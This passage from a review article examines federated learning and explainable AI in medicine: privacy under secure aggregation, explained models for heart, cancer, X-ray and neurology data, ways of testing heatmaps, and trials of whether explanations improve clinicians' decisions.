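Secure aggregation protects patients at another point, while the hospitals are training the model. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the two-variable score, hospital A contributes 0.2 to the creatinine weight and B contributes 0.3. If their secret number is 7.1, A sends 7.3 and B sends −6.8. The server adds these and gets the correct joint weight, 0.5, but neither message means anything alone. (With only two hospitals, A could subtract its own 0.2 and find B's contribution, so the method needs at least three.)

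An auditor would want to know that A arrived at 0.8 and B at 0.4. The gap might mean that they treat different patients or define kidney injury differently. The total is 0.5 in either case. A server that receives only totals can't discard an extreme update or run TraceFL. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues found several methods that use explanations to guard training against faulty or malicious sites, and any that compare sites one by one have the same problem.

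If the server receives only the total of six hospitals' updates, each hospital needs to add only about 41 per cent ($1/\sqrt{6}$) of the noise it would need if its update were visible, provided that the others add theirs honestly. A federation that gives the auditor access to individual updates must therefore also accept weaker privacy or add more noise, and more noise probably makes the explanations worse.

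A compromise is to keep the updates secret during training but have each hospital store its own, so that an auditor can inspect them after an incident. Recording a digital fingerprint of each update when it is made would stop a hospital from changing it later without being detected. However, the stored updates would be sensitive, and the audit would happen only after harm had occurred.

### Practical choices

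The simplest precaution is to compute explanations inside the hospital that treats the patient, so that her values stay there. The hospital can use its own patients as the background, but this loses the consistency of a background shared across hospitals. The hospital should also protect explanations like any other part of the record, with access controls, logs and limits on how long it keeps them.

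Hospitals can also release only coarse summaries, such as the three most important inputs, each marked as raising the risk "slightly" or "strongly". B's shares of 0.10 and 0.08 would then look identical, and nobody could work out the new patient's creatinine. Doctors would still notice a mistyped value of 11, but an auditor might miss a modest difference between patient groups. *DeepLeak* (2026) tested clipping, masking and adding noise on 15 explanation methods, and cut membership leaks by 46.5 to 95 per cent, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3 per cent. That loss is small for such a reduction, but the result applies to membership attacks on image models. In another test, a simple distortion of heatmaps lowered the success rate of a model-copying attack by less than one percentage point.

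Limiting who may ask for explanations, and how often, works best against outsiders, but an attacker may not need many queries. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, 100 queries were enough to copy a breast cancer model closely, and a busy clinic might make that many in a week. Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts, or build their own explanations from the predictions alone. The limits don't affect the training hospitals, which already have the weights. They do hinder independent researchers and patients' representatives, who would need many queries to show that a model treats one group unfairly. A federation could give these researchers and representatives supervised access to the model on a hospital's own computers, with a log of every query.

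## Medical uses so far and who checked the explanations

Medicine is the most common field for studies that combine federated learning with explanations, but few of these studies connected real hospitals. Of the 37 studies that Lopez-Ramos and colleagues reviewed, 15 (40.5 per cent) came from medicine and the life sciences, compared with 16.2 per cent from finance. Across all fields, nine of the 37 (24.3 per cent) used a real federation. One of those nine had 12 sites and the others had 10 or fewer. Tunduny and Shibwabo, whose search ran to 2024, counted seven health studies among 26.

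Federated medicine as a whole is a larger field but hardly more mature. In *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 107 healthcare studies, 10 of which reported a real deployment. They judged the vast majority of the studies unfit for clinical use because of flawed methods or underlying biases.

Li and colleagues' review of 22 federated heart studies examines the quality of the evidence most closely. Nine studies used data from separate institutions, eight relied mainly on artificial divisions of a data set, and five fell in between. Studies with data from separate institutions may still simulate the exchange of updates between them, as the Dutch heart valve researchers did. Li and colleagues rated 18 of the 22 studies at high risk of bias. They also concluded that researchers often assume their models are interpretable and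 seldom test this. Their checklist for future studies covers eight areas, from the clinical goal to monitoring after release, but has no item on explanations.

### Heart tracings

Tunduny and Shibwabo date the first study of explanations in federated learning to 2020. *Designing ECG Monitoring Healthcare System with Federated Transfer Learning and Explainable AI* (Raza, 2021) applied both to electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity.

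*Explainable Federated Learning for Multi-Class Heart Disease Diagnosis via ECG Fiducial Features* describes a network that works from fiducial features, which are measurements taken at landmarks on the tracing such as the peak of each beat. This choice helps the explanations, because a cardiologist can interpret a SHAP value for the interval between two landmarks but not one for a single point on a raw tracing. The system also uses LIME, which explains the network $f$ for one patient $x$ by finding a simple model $g$ that imitates it for similar patients:

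$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\ \big[\,L(f,g,x) + \Omega(g)\,\big]$$

Here $L$ measures how poorly $g$ approximates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. LIME generates the similar patients at random, so its explanation of the same heartbeat can differ between runs, as Tunduny and Shibwabo point out. SHAP and LIME cannot ensure clinical reliability, although the paper presents them as a way to do so, because both can be applied just as easily to unreliable models.

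*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes an ECG model trained on pooled data. The system calculates SHAP values for 40 features of a heartbeat, and a language model turns them into a written report. Twelve practising cardiologists found the explanations clear and plausible, and 11 of them reported more trust in the system. The model's AUC for abnormal beats was 0.985 on the main data set but fell to 0.940 and 0.915 on two outside data sets. Extra trust helps patients only when the model is right, so it would help to know whether the cardiologists' trust rose as much for wrong predictions as for right ones.

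In some of the best-tested federated heart research, doctors were compared with the model but did not judge the reasons for its predictions. Li and colleagues describe a study by Goto and colleagues, in which three sites trained models to detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. On outside data, the federated model reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 for models from single sites. In a group where 0.5 per cent of people had the disease, the federated model found 84 per cent of cases and human experts found 59 per cent. On that evidence, a hospital could reasonably adopt the model without knowing the reasons for its predictions, provided that false alarms stayed manageable.

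### Risk scores from hospital records

Studies that predict outcomes from hospital records more often use real patients from many hospitals, and several use plain logistic regression. The figures below are AUCs from Li and colleagues' review.

| What the model predicts | Sites | Type of model | Trained alone | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days of a heart valve replacement | 16 Dutch hospitals | Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
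| Death within 30 days of a heart attack | 16 regions in a trial | Logistic regression | 0.733 to 0.846 | 0.779 to 0.847 | 0.779 to 0.847 |
| Death within 30 days of a lung embolism | 5 Chinese hospitals, with others for testing | Logistic regression | | 0.811 | 0.835 |
| Outcome of heart failure | 23 institutions in Lombardy | Many decision trees | 0.617 | 0.727 | 0.736 |
| Emergency patients who will need critical care or do badly | 2 Korean hospitals | Small neural network | 0.910 | | 0.896 |

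The lung embolism study, *Federated-learning-based prognosis assessment model for acute pulmonary thromboembolism*, included patients from 12 hospitals. Its federated model appears to outperform the model trained on pooled data, but the two results may come from different test patients. The Korean hospitals' federated model did slightly worse than local training.

As with the two-variable kidney score, the weights explain a logistic regression without a heatmap or a panel of experts. Its last step turns the weighted sum into a probability:

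$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

The reasons given for a prediction can be right even when the predicted probability is wrong. Li and colleagues report that the Dutch model's calibration, meaning how well its predicted risks match the actual death rates, varied between hospitals outside the training group. Suppose a patient's weighted sum, including the constant $b$, is −3.2, which gives a predicted risk of 3.9 per cent. If deaths are more common at her hospital for reasons that the model doesn't include, the right constant there might be 0.8 higher, which would make her risk 8.3 per cent. Each variable would still add the same amount to the sum, so a doctor who checked only the reasons would not notice that the predicted risk was less than half of what it should be.

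Standardising the variables, as the Chinese researchers did, also makes the weights harder to interpret. Standardising expresses each value as a number of standard deviations from the average, so each weight applies to a change of one standard deviation. Suppose the weight for creatinine is 0.4 and each hospital standardises against its own patients. If the standard deviation is 0.5 at hospital A and 1.0 at hospital B, a one-unit rise in creatinine adds 0.8 to the score at A and 0.4 at B. The two hospitals would then have different models despite identical weights. A federation can avoid this by agreeing on one average and one standard deviation for each variable, which the sites can calculate from shared totals.

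### Cancer and tissue slides

Dash, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for early endometrial cancer diagnosis using multimodal clinical data*, asked experts to rate heatmaps from a system meant for federated use. The system separates early from advanced cancer of the womb lining, using microscope slides and clinical records. The researchers split data from 529 patients in one public collection into five simulated sites of similar size, with the same mix of early and advanced cases. The system reached an AUC of 0.95, against 0.89 for the slides alone and 0.81 for the clinical records alone.

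Two people with experience of reading tissue slides rated a subset of the heatmaps as clinically relevant, partially relevant or not relevant, and settled disagreements by discussion. Dash and colleagues report that "the majority" were clinically or partially relevant, but they don't give the number of heatmaps or the number in each category. "The majority" could therefore mean that 51 per cent were partially relevant and the rest were not relevant.

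The explanation of the clinical records has a worse problem, because one of the model's inputs, the tumour's stage, already gave the answer. Dash and colleagues defined early cancer as stages I and II and advanced cancer as stages III and IV, so a doctor who knows the stage doesn't need the prediction. Stage was the most influential variable, followed by the tumour's grade and the patient's age, and they take this as a sign that the model agrees with medical knowledge.

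Anyone who knew the stage could sort all 529 patients correctly with a single rule, yet the model that used only the clinical records misclassified 22 per cent of the test patients. Either the model made poor use of the stage or the paper doesn't describe the inputs correctly, and a doctor can't rely on the ranking in either case. The evidence on federation is also unclear. One table lists variant A4 as lacking federated training, while another lists it as the federated version and compares it with the pooled model.

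Federated learning has a longer history in breast cancer. *Medical Imaging Applications of Federated Learning* traces it to a study in which Roth and colleagues classified breast density on mammograms from several institutions. Later groups worked on aligning data from different sites and recognising cancer in tissue slides. These studies focus on classification and make little use of explanations.

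Ogier du Terrail and colleagues predicted from tissue how triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the three receptors doctors usually test for, would respond to chemotherapy given before surgery. According to the lung embolism paper, which reviews earlier federated work, joint training improved the predictions and made them as good as those of the best existing methods, which need experts to annotate data by hand. Li, Xu and colleagues list the study among those with at most 10 sites and between 100 and 1,000 patients.

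Training without annotations saves pathologists time, but it gives them more reason to check explanations of what the model relies on. When experts mark the relevant tissue before training, they partly decide which features the model uses. A model trained only on slides and outcomes could rely on a new biological sign or on a stain that one hospital's laboratory uses.

### Chest X-rays and the FedIHRAS radiologists

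FedIHRAS (Serrano, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) used by far the most data of the explained systems in this section, about 874,000 chest X-rays from four public collections, each of which stood in for one hospital. The system looks for 14 kinds of finding, outlines the organs, makes Grad-CAM heatmaps and writes a report. It reached an average AUC of 0.911 over nine conditions, compared with 0.922 for a pooled model and 0.887 for ordinary federated averaging. The average in a separate table of results for each simulated hospital is 0.878, which may be lower partly because the 0.911 covers fewer conditions.

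The abstract describes "strong agreement with expert radiologist assessments". The assessment went like this:

1. Serrano and colleagues recruited eight certified radiologists, four with more than 10 years of experience in chest imaging and four with between 3 and 10 years.
2. Each radiologist received 200 randomly chosen cases, which made 1,600 evaluations in all. Each case consisted of an X-ray and a report written by AI.
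3. The radiologists didn't know whether FedIHRAS or the pooled system had written the report.
4. They rated each report from one to five for diagnostic accuracy, clinical relevance and completeness.

The radiologists judged the written reports, not the heatmaps, and the reports don't explain the diagnoses. A ResNet-50 network classifies the X-rays, while the report generator uses a different network, BioViL, which stays fixed during training. A report could therefore mention fluid on the left side when the classifier had responded to something else. Report quality still matters to a hospital that wants help with reporting, but it does not show why the classifier reached its answer.

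The study included only adults with at least one confirmed finding, so the radiologists never saw what the system writes about a healthy chest. Serrano and colleagues report close agreement between the raters, with a weighted kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Close agreement doesn't show that the ratings were high, and the table of clinical results doesn't include the average ratings. The table gives accuracy, sensitivity and specificity for five conditions, but its average accuracy of 94.3 per cent doesn't match the five accuracy figures, which average 93.4.

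The researchers assessed the heatmaps separately, by measuring their overlap with regions that radiologists had marked. The federated model kept 99.5 per cent of the pooled model's overlap and 97.9 per cent of its score in the pointing game, which tests whether the hottest point of the map falls inside the marked region. These percentages compare the federated model only with the pooled one. If the pooled heatmaps had an overlap of 0.40 with the radiologists' regions, the federated ones would have 0.398, and both would miss much of what the radiologists marked.

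Studies of other federated X-ray systems judge the heatmaps by how they look. *U-FDL-PPE*, a system for predicting viral disease, uses a chest X-ray from a suspected COVID-19 case to illustrate how heatmaps could help doctors verify and trust its predictions. *OsteoNet-X*, which looks for osteoporosis on knee X-rays, highlights the bone edges and joints, which the paper takes as agreement with known signs of bone health. However, bone edges and joints make up most of a knee X-ray, so a network trained to tell left knees from right ones would probably highlight them too. The federated version of OsteoNet-X did clearly worse than the version trained on pooled data, which the researchers attribute to differences between the sites.

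### Eyes, brains and movement

Of the two eye studies covered earlier, only the one by Penzel and colleagues checked its explanations against ophthalmologists' judgement. For brain disease, the evidence consists mostly of comparisons between models. *Manual federated simulation for multiple sclerosis integrating XGBoost algorithm with SHAP explanation* describes a simulated federation of two sites using XGBoost, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence. The same four clinical features ranked highest in the ordinary and federated versions, and the researchers attribute the differences in ranking to a gap between the two local models. They take the agreement as a sign that the federated model learned well. The agreement also fits the earlier finding that federation preserves explanations better for tables than for scans.

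Doctors can check a federated model's outline of a brain tumour directly against the scan. The lung embolism paper cites work by Pati and colleagues on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Compared with a model trained on public data, joint training improved the outline of the part that surgeons can target by 33 per cent and that of the whole tumour by 23 per cent. A surgeon doesn't learn from the outline why the model drew the line there, but she can see whether it is in the wrong place, which is often what she needs.

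Paneru (2025), in *Prediction of Freezing of Gait in Parkinson's Disease using Explainable AI*, used motion-sensor data to study episodes in which people with Parkinson's disease suddenly can't step forward. A combination of several models recognised the episodes with nearly 99 per cent accuracy, and in the SHAP analysis, the most influential input was time in seconds. Paneru also proposes federated training across patients' devices, but with a different kind of network, so the accuracy and the explanation may not carry over to the federated version.

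A neurologist should find that explanation worrying. If "time" means the seconds since a recording began, it doesn't measure how the patient is walking. Patients in such tests may follow a set course, so freezing may happen at about the same moment in many recordings, for example when they have to turn. The model could also have been trained on neighbouring moments from the same recording, in which case the time alone would almost be enough to predict freezing. Either way, the accuracy might drop sharply when the patient is walking at home.

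### From joint training to use on the ward

Some federations have gone beyond simulation. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* (Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment across Germany for tissue slides that runs behind hospital firewalls. The team includes researchers from university hospitals in Cologne, Berlin and Leipzig. Li, Xu and colleagues mention two European projects, HealthChain and DRAGON, that aim to bring federated models for cancer and COVID-19 into several hospitals.

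A model may be called deployed when hospitals have trained it together over a real network, even if no doctor has used it to treat a patient. In a statin study reviewed by Li and colleagues, Kim and colleagues trained models at three Korean hospitals to predict whether a patient would reach a treatment target. They selected a neural network for deployment because it missed the fewest patients who would reach the target, so readability wasn't the deciding factor. None of the 22 heart studies reported a complete plan for monitoring or updating a model after release.

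None of the systems in this section comes with evidence that doctors see its explanations in routine care. With little experience elsewhere to draw on, the Irish hospital in the earlier example would have to find out for itself how often doctors open the explanations, whether reading them takes too long on a busy ward, and what happens when a model update changes the reasons for a patient's score.

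### What an expert's approval can show

An expert's approval of a heatmap shows only that the heatmap is plausible, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, and the womb cancer and Parkinson's studies show how badly that approval can mislead. A specialist would accept tumour stage as the main reason for calling a cancer advanced, and so overlook that the model received the answer as an input. A specialist would probably reject elapsed time as a reason for predicting a freeze, although that explanation points to a possible fault in the model. A hospital that selected models by how much specialists liked their explanations would keep the womb cancer model and might never investigate the Parkinson's one.

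Researchers rarely go further than looking. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, reviewed 61 studies, which were not specifically about federated models, and listed how each one evaluated its explanations. Their list adds up as follows:

| Type of evaluation | Studies |
|---|---|
| The researchers looked at the explanations and described them | 27 |
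| Experts reviewed them | 12 |
| Comparison with regions that experts had marked | 6 |
| Other numerical measures | 8 |
| Ranking of the inputs by importance | 3 |
| Usability test or questionnaire | 3 |
| Removing parts of the model or input | 2 |

In 39 of the 61 studies, the only evaluation was someone looking at the explanations. Using several explanation methods doesn't make up for the lack of numerical tests. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, another review that isn't limited to federated models, describes a study of 12,446 kidney scans that used LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM together. The researchers suggested that the explanations could make doctors more willing to accept the model, but they reported no numerical test of whether the explanations were faithful or stable.

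### Testing a heatmap

The scrambling check that Lago and colleagues describe, often called a randomisation test, doesn't need an expert. The two-filter X-ray network from the section on computing explanations shows how it works. Its filters had weights of 0.6 and −0.2 for pneumonia, so a patch in the lower left lung scored 2.8 and a patch near the shoulder scored zero. Suppose scrambling the network changes these weights to −0.2 and 0.6. The lung patch now gets −0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = −0.4, which Grad-CAM sets to zero, and the shoulder patch gets −0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.2. The bright spot moves from the lung to the shoulder, so the original heatmap did depend on what the network had learned.

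A method that mostly traces edges would fail a randomisation test, because it would draw the same ribs and the same outline of the heart before and after the model's weights were scrambled. Radiologists might well prefer its pictures, since sharp anatomical outlines look more convincing than a blurred patch of colour. The test can therefore reject an explanation that experts would approve. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong patches.

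Localisation tests compare the heatmap with a region marked by an expert, as Serrano and colleagues did. This is more exact than asking whether the map looks right, and researchers can do it for thousands of images. But it still measures agreement with the radiologist, so a faithful heatmap scores zero if the network relies on the word "portable" in the corner of the film.

Localisation scores also need a baseline. An enlarged heart takes up much of the middle of a chest X-ray, so a map with a bright centre would do well in the pointing game even if it were the same for every patient. A small collapsed area at the edge of a lung is much harder to hit by chance. If a federation reports one average for all conditions, good heatmaps for large organs could therefore hide poor ones for small findings. It would be better to report each condition separately, next to the score of a fixed central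 blob.

The removal tests described earlier come closer to measuring faithfulness, though they favour models that lose confidence easily. Al-Hammad and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of test, since each one misses something. This suits a federation quite well, because each hospital can scramble its copy of the joint model, delete regions from its own images, compare heatmaps with its radiologists' markings, and share only the average scores.

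Some checks are simple enough to run on every image. *Explainable CNN–Radiomics Fusion and Ensemble Learning for Multimodal Lesion Classification*, a study of dental X-rays, rejected any heatmap whose highlighted area covered less than 1 per cent of the image or more than 30 per cent of its outer border. This rule rejected 647 of 2,285 heatmaps (28 per cent). The researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 and found that the rule caught 95 per cent of the bad heatmaps and passed 87 per cent of the good ones. If those rates hold for the whole set, about 19 per cent of the heatmaps were bad, so the rule also rejected a fair number of good ones.

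The rule would stop the software from showing doctors obviously broken heatmaps, but the remaining ones could still be unfaithful. Hospitals in a federation should also compare the share of heatmaps rejected at each site. If the rule rejected 10 per cent at five hospitals and 50 per cent at the sixth, the sixth should check its scanner settings and image cropping before its doctors use the model.

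## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation is useful if clinicians decide better with it than they would with the prediction alone. Comparing clinicians who have no AI with clinicians who see a prediction and its explanation can't show this, because the prediction may have done all the work. A proper test needs three conditions: no AI, the prediction, and the prediction with its explanation. If $A_0$, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the clinicians' accuracy in these conditions, the total gain is

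$$A_2 - A_0 = (A_1 - A_0) + (A_2 - A_1)$$

and only $A_2 - A_1$ measures the explanation.

No trial seems to have tested whether explanations of a federated model's predictions improve clinicians' decisions. Serrano and colleagues came closest by having radiologists rate written reports, but nobody made a diagnosis while viewing the heatmaps. The evidence below therefore comes from models trained on pooled data and from one general-purpose language model.

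### Skin lesions and brain tumours

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians went through the three conditions in order, distinguishing melanomas from harmless moles on magnified photographs. The explanation named features that dermatologists already use, such as thick branched lines or grey patterns, and outlined each one on the image. The system also used these features to make its diagnosis, calling a lesion a melanoma when it detected at least two of them.

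In a follow-up, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each, with no condition without AI. A third study used heatmaps to help 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. It is one of 51 studies of explanations for medical images that Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

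| Task | Clinicians | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | 116 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma, 2025 | 76 | | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain tumour grade | 35 | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

In the 2024 melanoma study and the brain tumour study, the prediction produced nearly all the gain. The explanation added 0.9 percentage points in the first and 0.8 in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. Neurosurgeons made 875 readings in each condition, so 0.8 points is about seven readings.

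The averages combine improvements and declines. With explanations, 52 of the 116 clinicians in the 2024 study became more accurate, 34 became less accurate and 30 stayed the same. Among the neurosurgeons, 31 per cent of the decisions that changed after an explanation changed for the worse. The researchers had chosen their heatmap method from 16 candidates because it did best on computational tests of faithfulness, so a poor choice of method doesn't easily explain the result.

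The 2025 study found a statistically significant gain of 2.8 points, which is less than half an image per dermatologist. Every dermatologist saw the images first with the plain prediction and then again with the explanation, so some of the gain may come from the second look. Chanda and colleagues respond that doctors remember medical images poorly, but people can also improve with practice at the task. The researchers could have settled this by showing half the dermatologists the explanations first.

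They suggest three other reasons why the result differs from the earlier one. The model's balanced accuracy was higher, at 86.5 per cent against 81. The dermatologists only had to diagnose, without also rating their confidence and trust. And the system showed only the explanation it was most certain of, whereas the earlier one showed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. The last change would be the most useful to a hospital designing a display, but all three were made at once, so the study can't show which mattered.

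### Explanations written by a language model

A randomised trial of radiologists found a much larger effect. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, in one of three formats: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

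Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain answer. Those who saw the list of five were only 2.5 points more accurate than those working alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

But the format also changed the quality of the advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave a plain answer, a net difference of one case in 20. That one case could account for about 4.5 of the 7.2 points if nearly every radiologist followed the right answer and none would have found it alone. When Spitzer and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for whether the advice was correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases where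 all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though this also removed the cases where the advice could make the most difference.

They conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice the model's mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the advice was wrong, radiologists followed it this often:

| Format | Wrong diagnosis, correct supporting text | Wrong diagnosis, wrong supporting text |
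|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often when the model gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave a plain answer. They were much worse at catching errors when it listed five possible diagnoses, possibly because such a list looks complete and discourages readers from considering others.

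### A model made wrong on purpose

Supporters of explanations mainly hope they will protect doctors from faulty models. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this hope with deliberately faulty models. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the researchers recruited doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant worked through nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

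Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model's predictions, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points over their baseline. Systematically biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the drop. The 4.4-point gain includes the effect of the predictions, so it overstates what the explanations contributed.

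The explanations revealed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted information with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Amann and colleagues expect an explanation to help in this situation because it shows that the model relies on something with no medical meaning. The clinicians still followed the model too often. They were trying to diagnose a patient, which is a different task from using a coloured patch on the ribs to work out that a model has learned to use age.

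Other studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues had similar results. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, the researchers drew the explanations by hand, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. In a study of ten clinicians, participants followed the AI 86 per cent of the time, even on cases the researchers had deliberately misclassified. In an eye-tracking study, doctors spent no more time looking at the explanation when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

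### When more trust helps

In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations raised clinicians' trust in the system by 17.5 per cent and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3 per cent, but their accuracy barely changed. Whether the extra trust is good depends on whether the predictions clinicians trust are correct.

Suppose a doctor has to answer yes or no, and a model is right in a share $a$ of cases. She follows its advice with probability $r$ when it is right and $w$ when it is wrong. Her accuracy is then

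$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

If an explanation raises both $r$ and $w$ by the same amount $d$, the clinician's accuracy changes by $(2a-1)\,d$. Her accuracy therefore improves whenever the model is right more than half the time, even though she has become no better at telling good advice from bad.

| What the doctor sees | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Her accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | Her accuracy if the model is right 40% of the time |
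|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 85% | 60% | 76% | 58% |
| Explanation that makes all advice more convincing | 90% | 65% | 79% | 57% |
| Explanation that makes only right advice more convincing | 90% | 45% | 83% | 69% |

Trust is calibrated when clinicians trust the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong, as in the bottom row. The middle row shows automation bias getting worse. In a trial that uses only a good model, the middle explanation would appear to add three points, and the harm would appear only where the model does badly, for instance on an unfamiliar scanner or in patients from a group missing from the training data.

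*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an extreme case, in which participants saw only correct advice. With $a = 1$, the formula reduces to $r$, so anything that makes the advice more persuasive improves accuracy, whether or not it explains anything. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice has different consequences and leave it to later work.

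The melanoma data show little sign that clinicians calibrated their trust to the system's reliability. When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63 per cent of the time without explanations and 67.9 per cent with them. That rise could be due to chance, but the data show no fall. The system also displayed how certain it was, yet average trust was almost the same when it was certain (6.95 out of 10) as when it was not (6.96). Trust depended far more on whether the system agreed with the clinician, averaging 7.55 when it did and 4.8 when it didn't. Chanda and colleagues count the increase in trust as progress towards clinical use, which seems premature because nobody has shown that the extra trust went to the right predictions.

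### Shuffled explanations as a control

Drug trials use a placebo because people may feel better simply from taking a pill. Studies of explanations need a similar control, since any extra text or picture may make a doctor slow down, feel reassured or look again.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' insulin dosing with and without explanations. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 hospital patients in three rounds at least a week apart, first without AI, then with a recommended dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. Their doses differed from those set by three specialists by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant. The clinicians' confidence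 rose from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 7.79 with the recommended dose and 8.49 with the explanation.

The researchers then repeated the exercise on ten cases with faulty explanations. They shuffled the factors so that each was shown with another's contribution, had experts remove any combination that might be medically reasonable, and did not tell the clinicians. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, and the four junior clinicians were hurt most.

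This result shows that the clinicians were responding to what the explanation contained, which the three ordinary conditions can't show. If any list of factors had worked equally well, shuffling would have made no difference. The result also shows that people who learn from a good explanation can be misled by a bad one. The evidence is thin, with eight clinicians and ten cases. He and colleagues also scored the outcome with an index that mixes accuracy and confidence, so it doesn't show how much the doses themselves changed.

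The genuine explanations had a different weakness, because the researchers had adjusted the explanation method until its output agreed with medical knowledge but had not changed the model that set the doses. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone from 6 units to 3 and his blood sugar after lunch had risen. In the original explanation, this combination counted as a reason to lower the dose, which is medically wrong. In the adjusted version, it counted as a reason to raise the dose. If the model really had used the combination wrongly, the original explanation described the model accurately, and the adjustment removed the only warning of the mistake. Clinicians would find the adjusted version more plausible and would trust it most in the cases where the model had made this kind of mistake.

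### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians want explanations. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians reviewed five invented patients whom a model had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care within a day. They saw three kinds of explanation for each patient: feature attributions, counterfactuals (changes to the patient's values that would lower the risk) and if-then rules. On a scale from −2 to +2, they agreed more strongly that attributions increased their trust (0.54) than that counterfactuals (0.37) or rules (0.30) did. Eighteen of the 39 wanted to see several kinds together, and 30 preferred a short list of the main factors to a complete one. Physicians valued explanations more after using them, but nurses did not, perhaps because nurses more often follow set protocols.

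Every patient in the study was high-risk and the clinicians knew it, so none of them could wrongly trust the model. They also made no treatment decisions. The most concrete effect was that, after seeing an attribution, the clinicians changed the rank of 0.81 signs on average in their own list of the five most important warning signs. Brown and colleagues recommend that developers put attributions first. That is a sound guide to what hospital staff will accept, but not to what will help them.

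Specialists also differ in the explanations they prefer. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) asked five experienced gastroenterologists about several kinds of explanation for a model that finds abnormalities in the gut. Most wanted a single kind, to keep things simple, but they disagreed on which. One gastroenterologist wanted none during a procedure and thought explanations were more useful to scientists.

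Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how it affects them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors set doses of two drugs for a series of patients. AI suggestions strongly influenced their doses, but adding a list of important factors had no further effect. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanation was did not correlate with whether it had changed their prescriptions. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists that Ud Din and colleagues rate among the most reliable, participants often overestimated how well they understood the model's output.

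Clinicians in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies, regard explanations as most important when the AI disagrees with them, and this preference fits the behavioural evidence. In the 2025 melanoma study, which used eye tracking, dermatologists who were shown explanations settled their gaze on a point 22.7 times on average when they disagreed with the system and 16.7 times when they agreed. A display could therefore keep the explanation closed until the doctor has entered her own view, then open it if the AI disagrees. This would save time on easy cases, but it would do nothing about errors that the doctor and the model share.

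### Why the results differ

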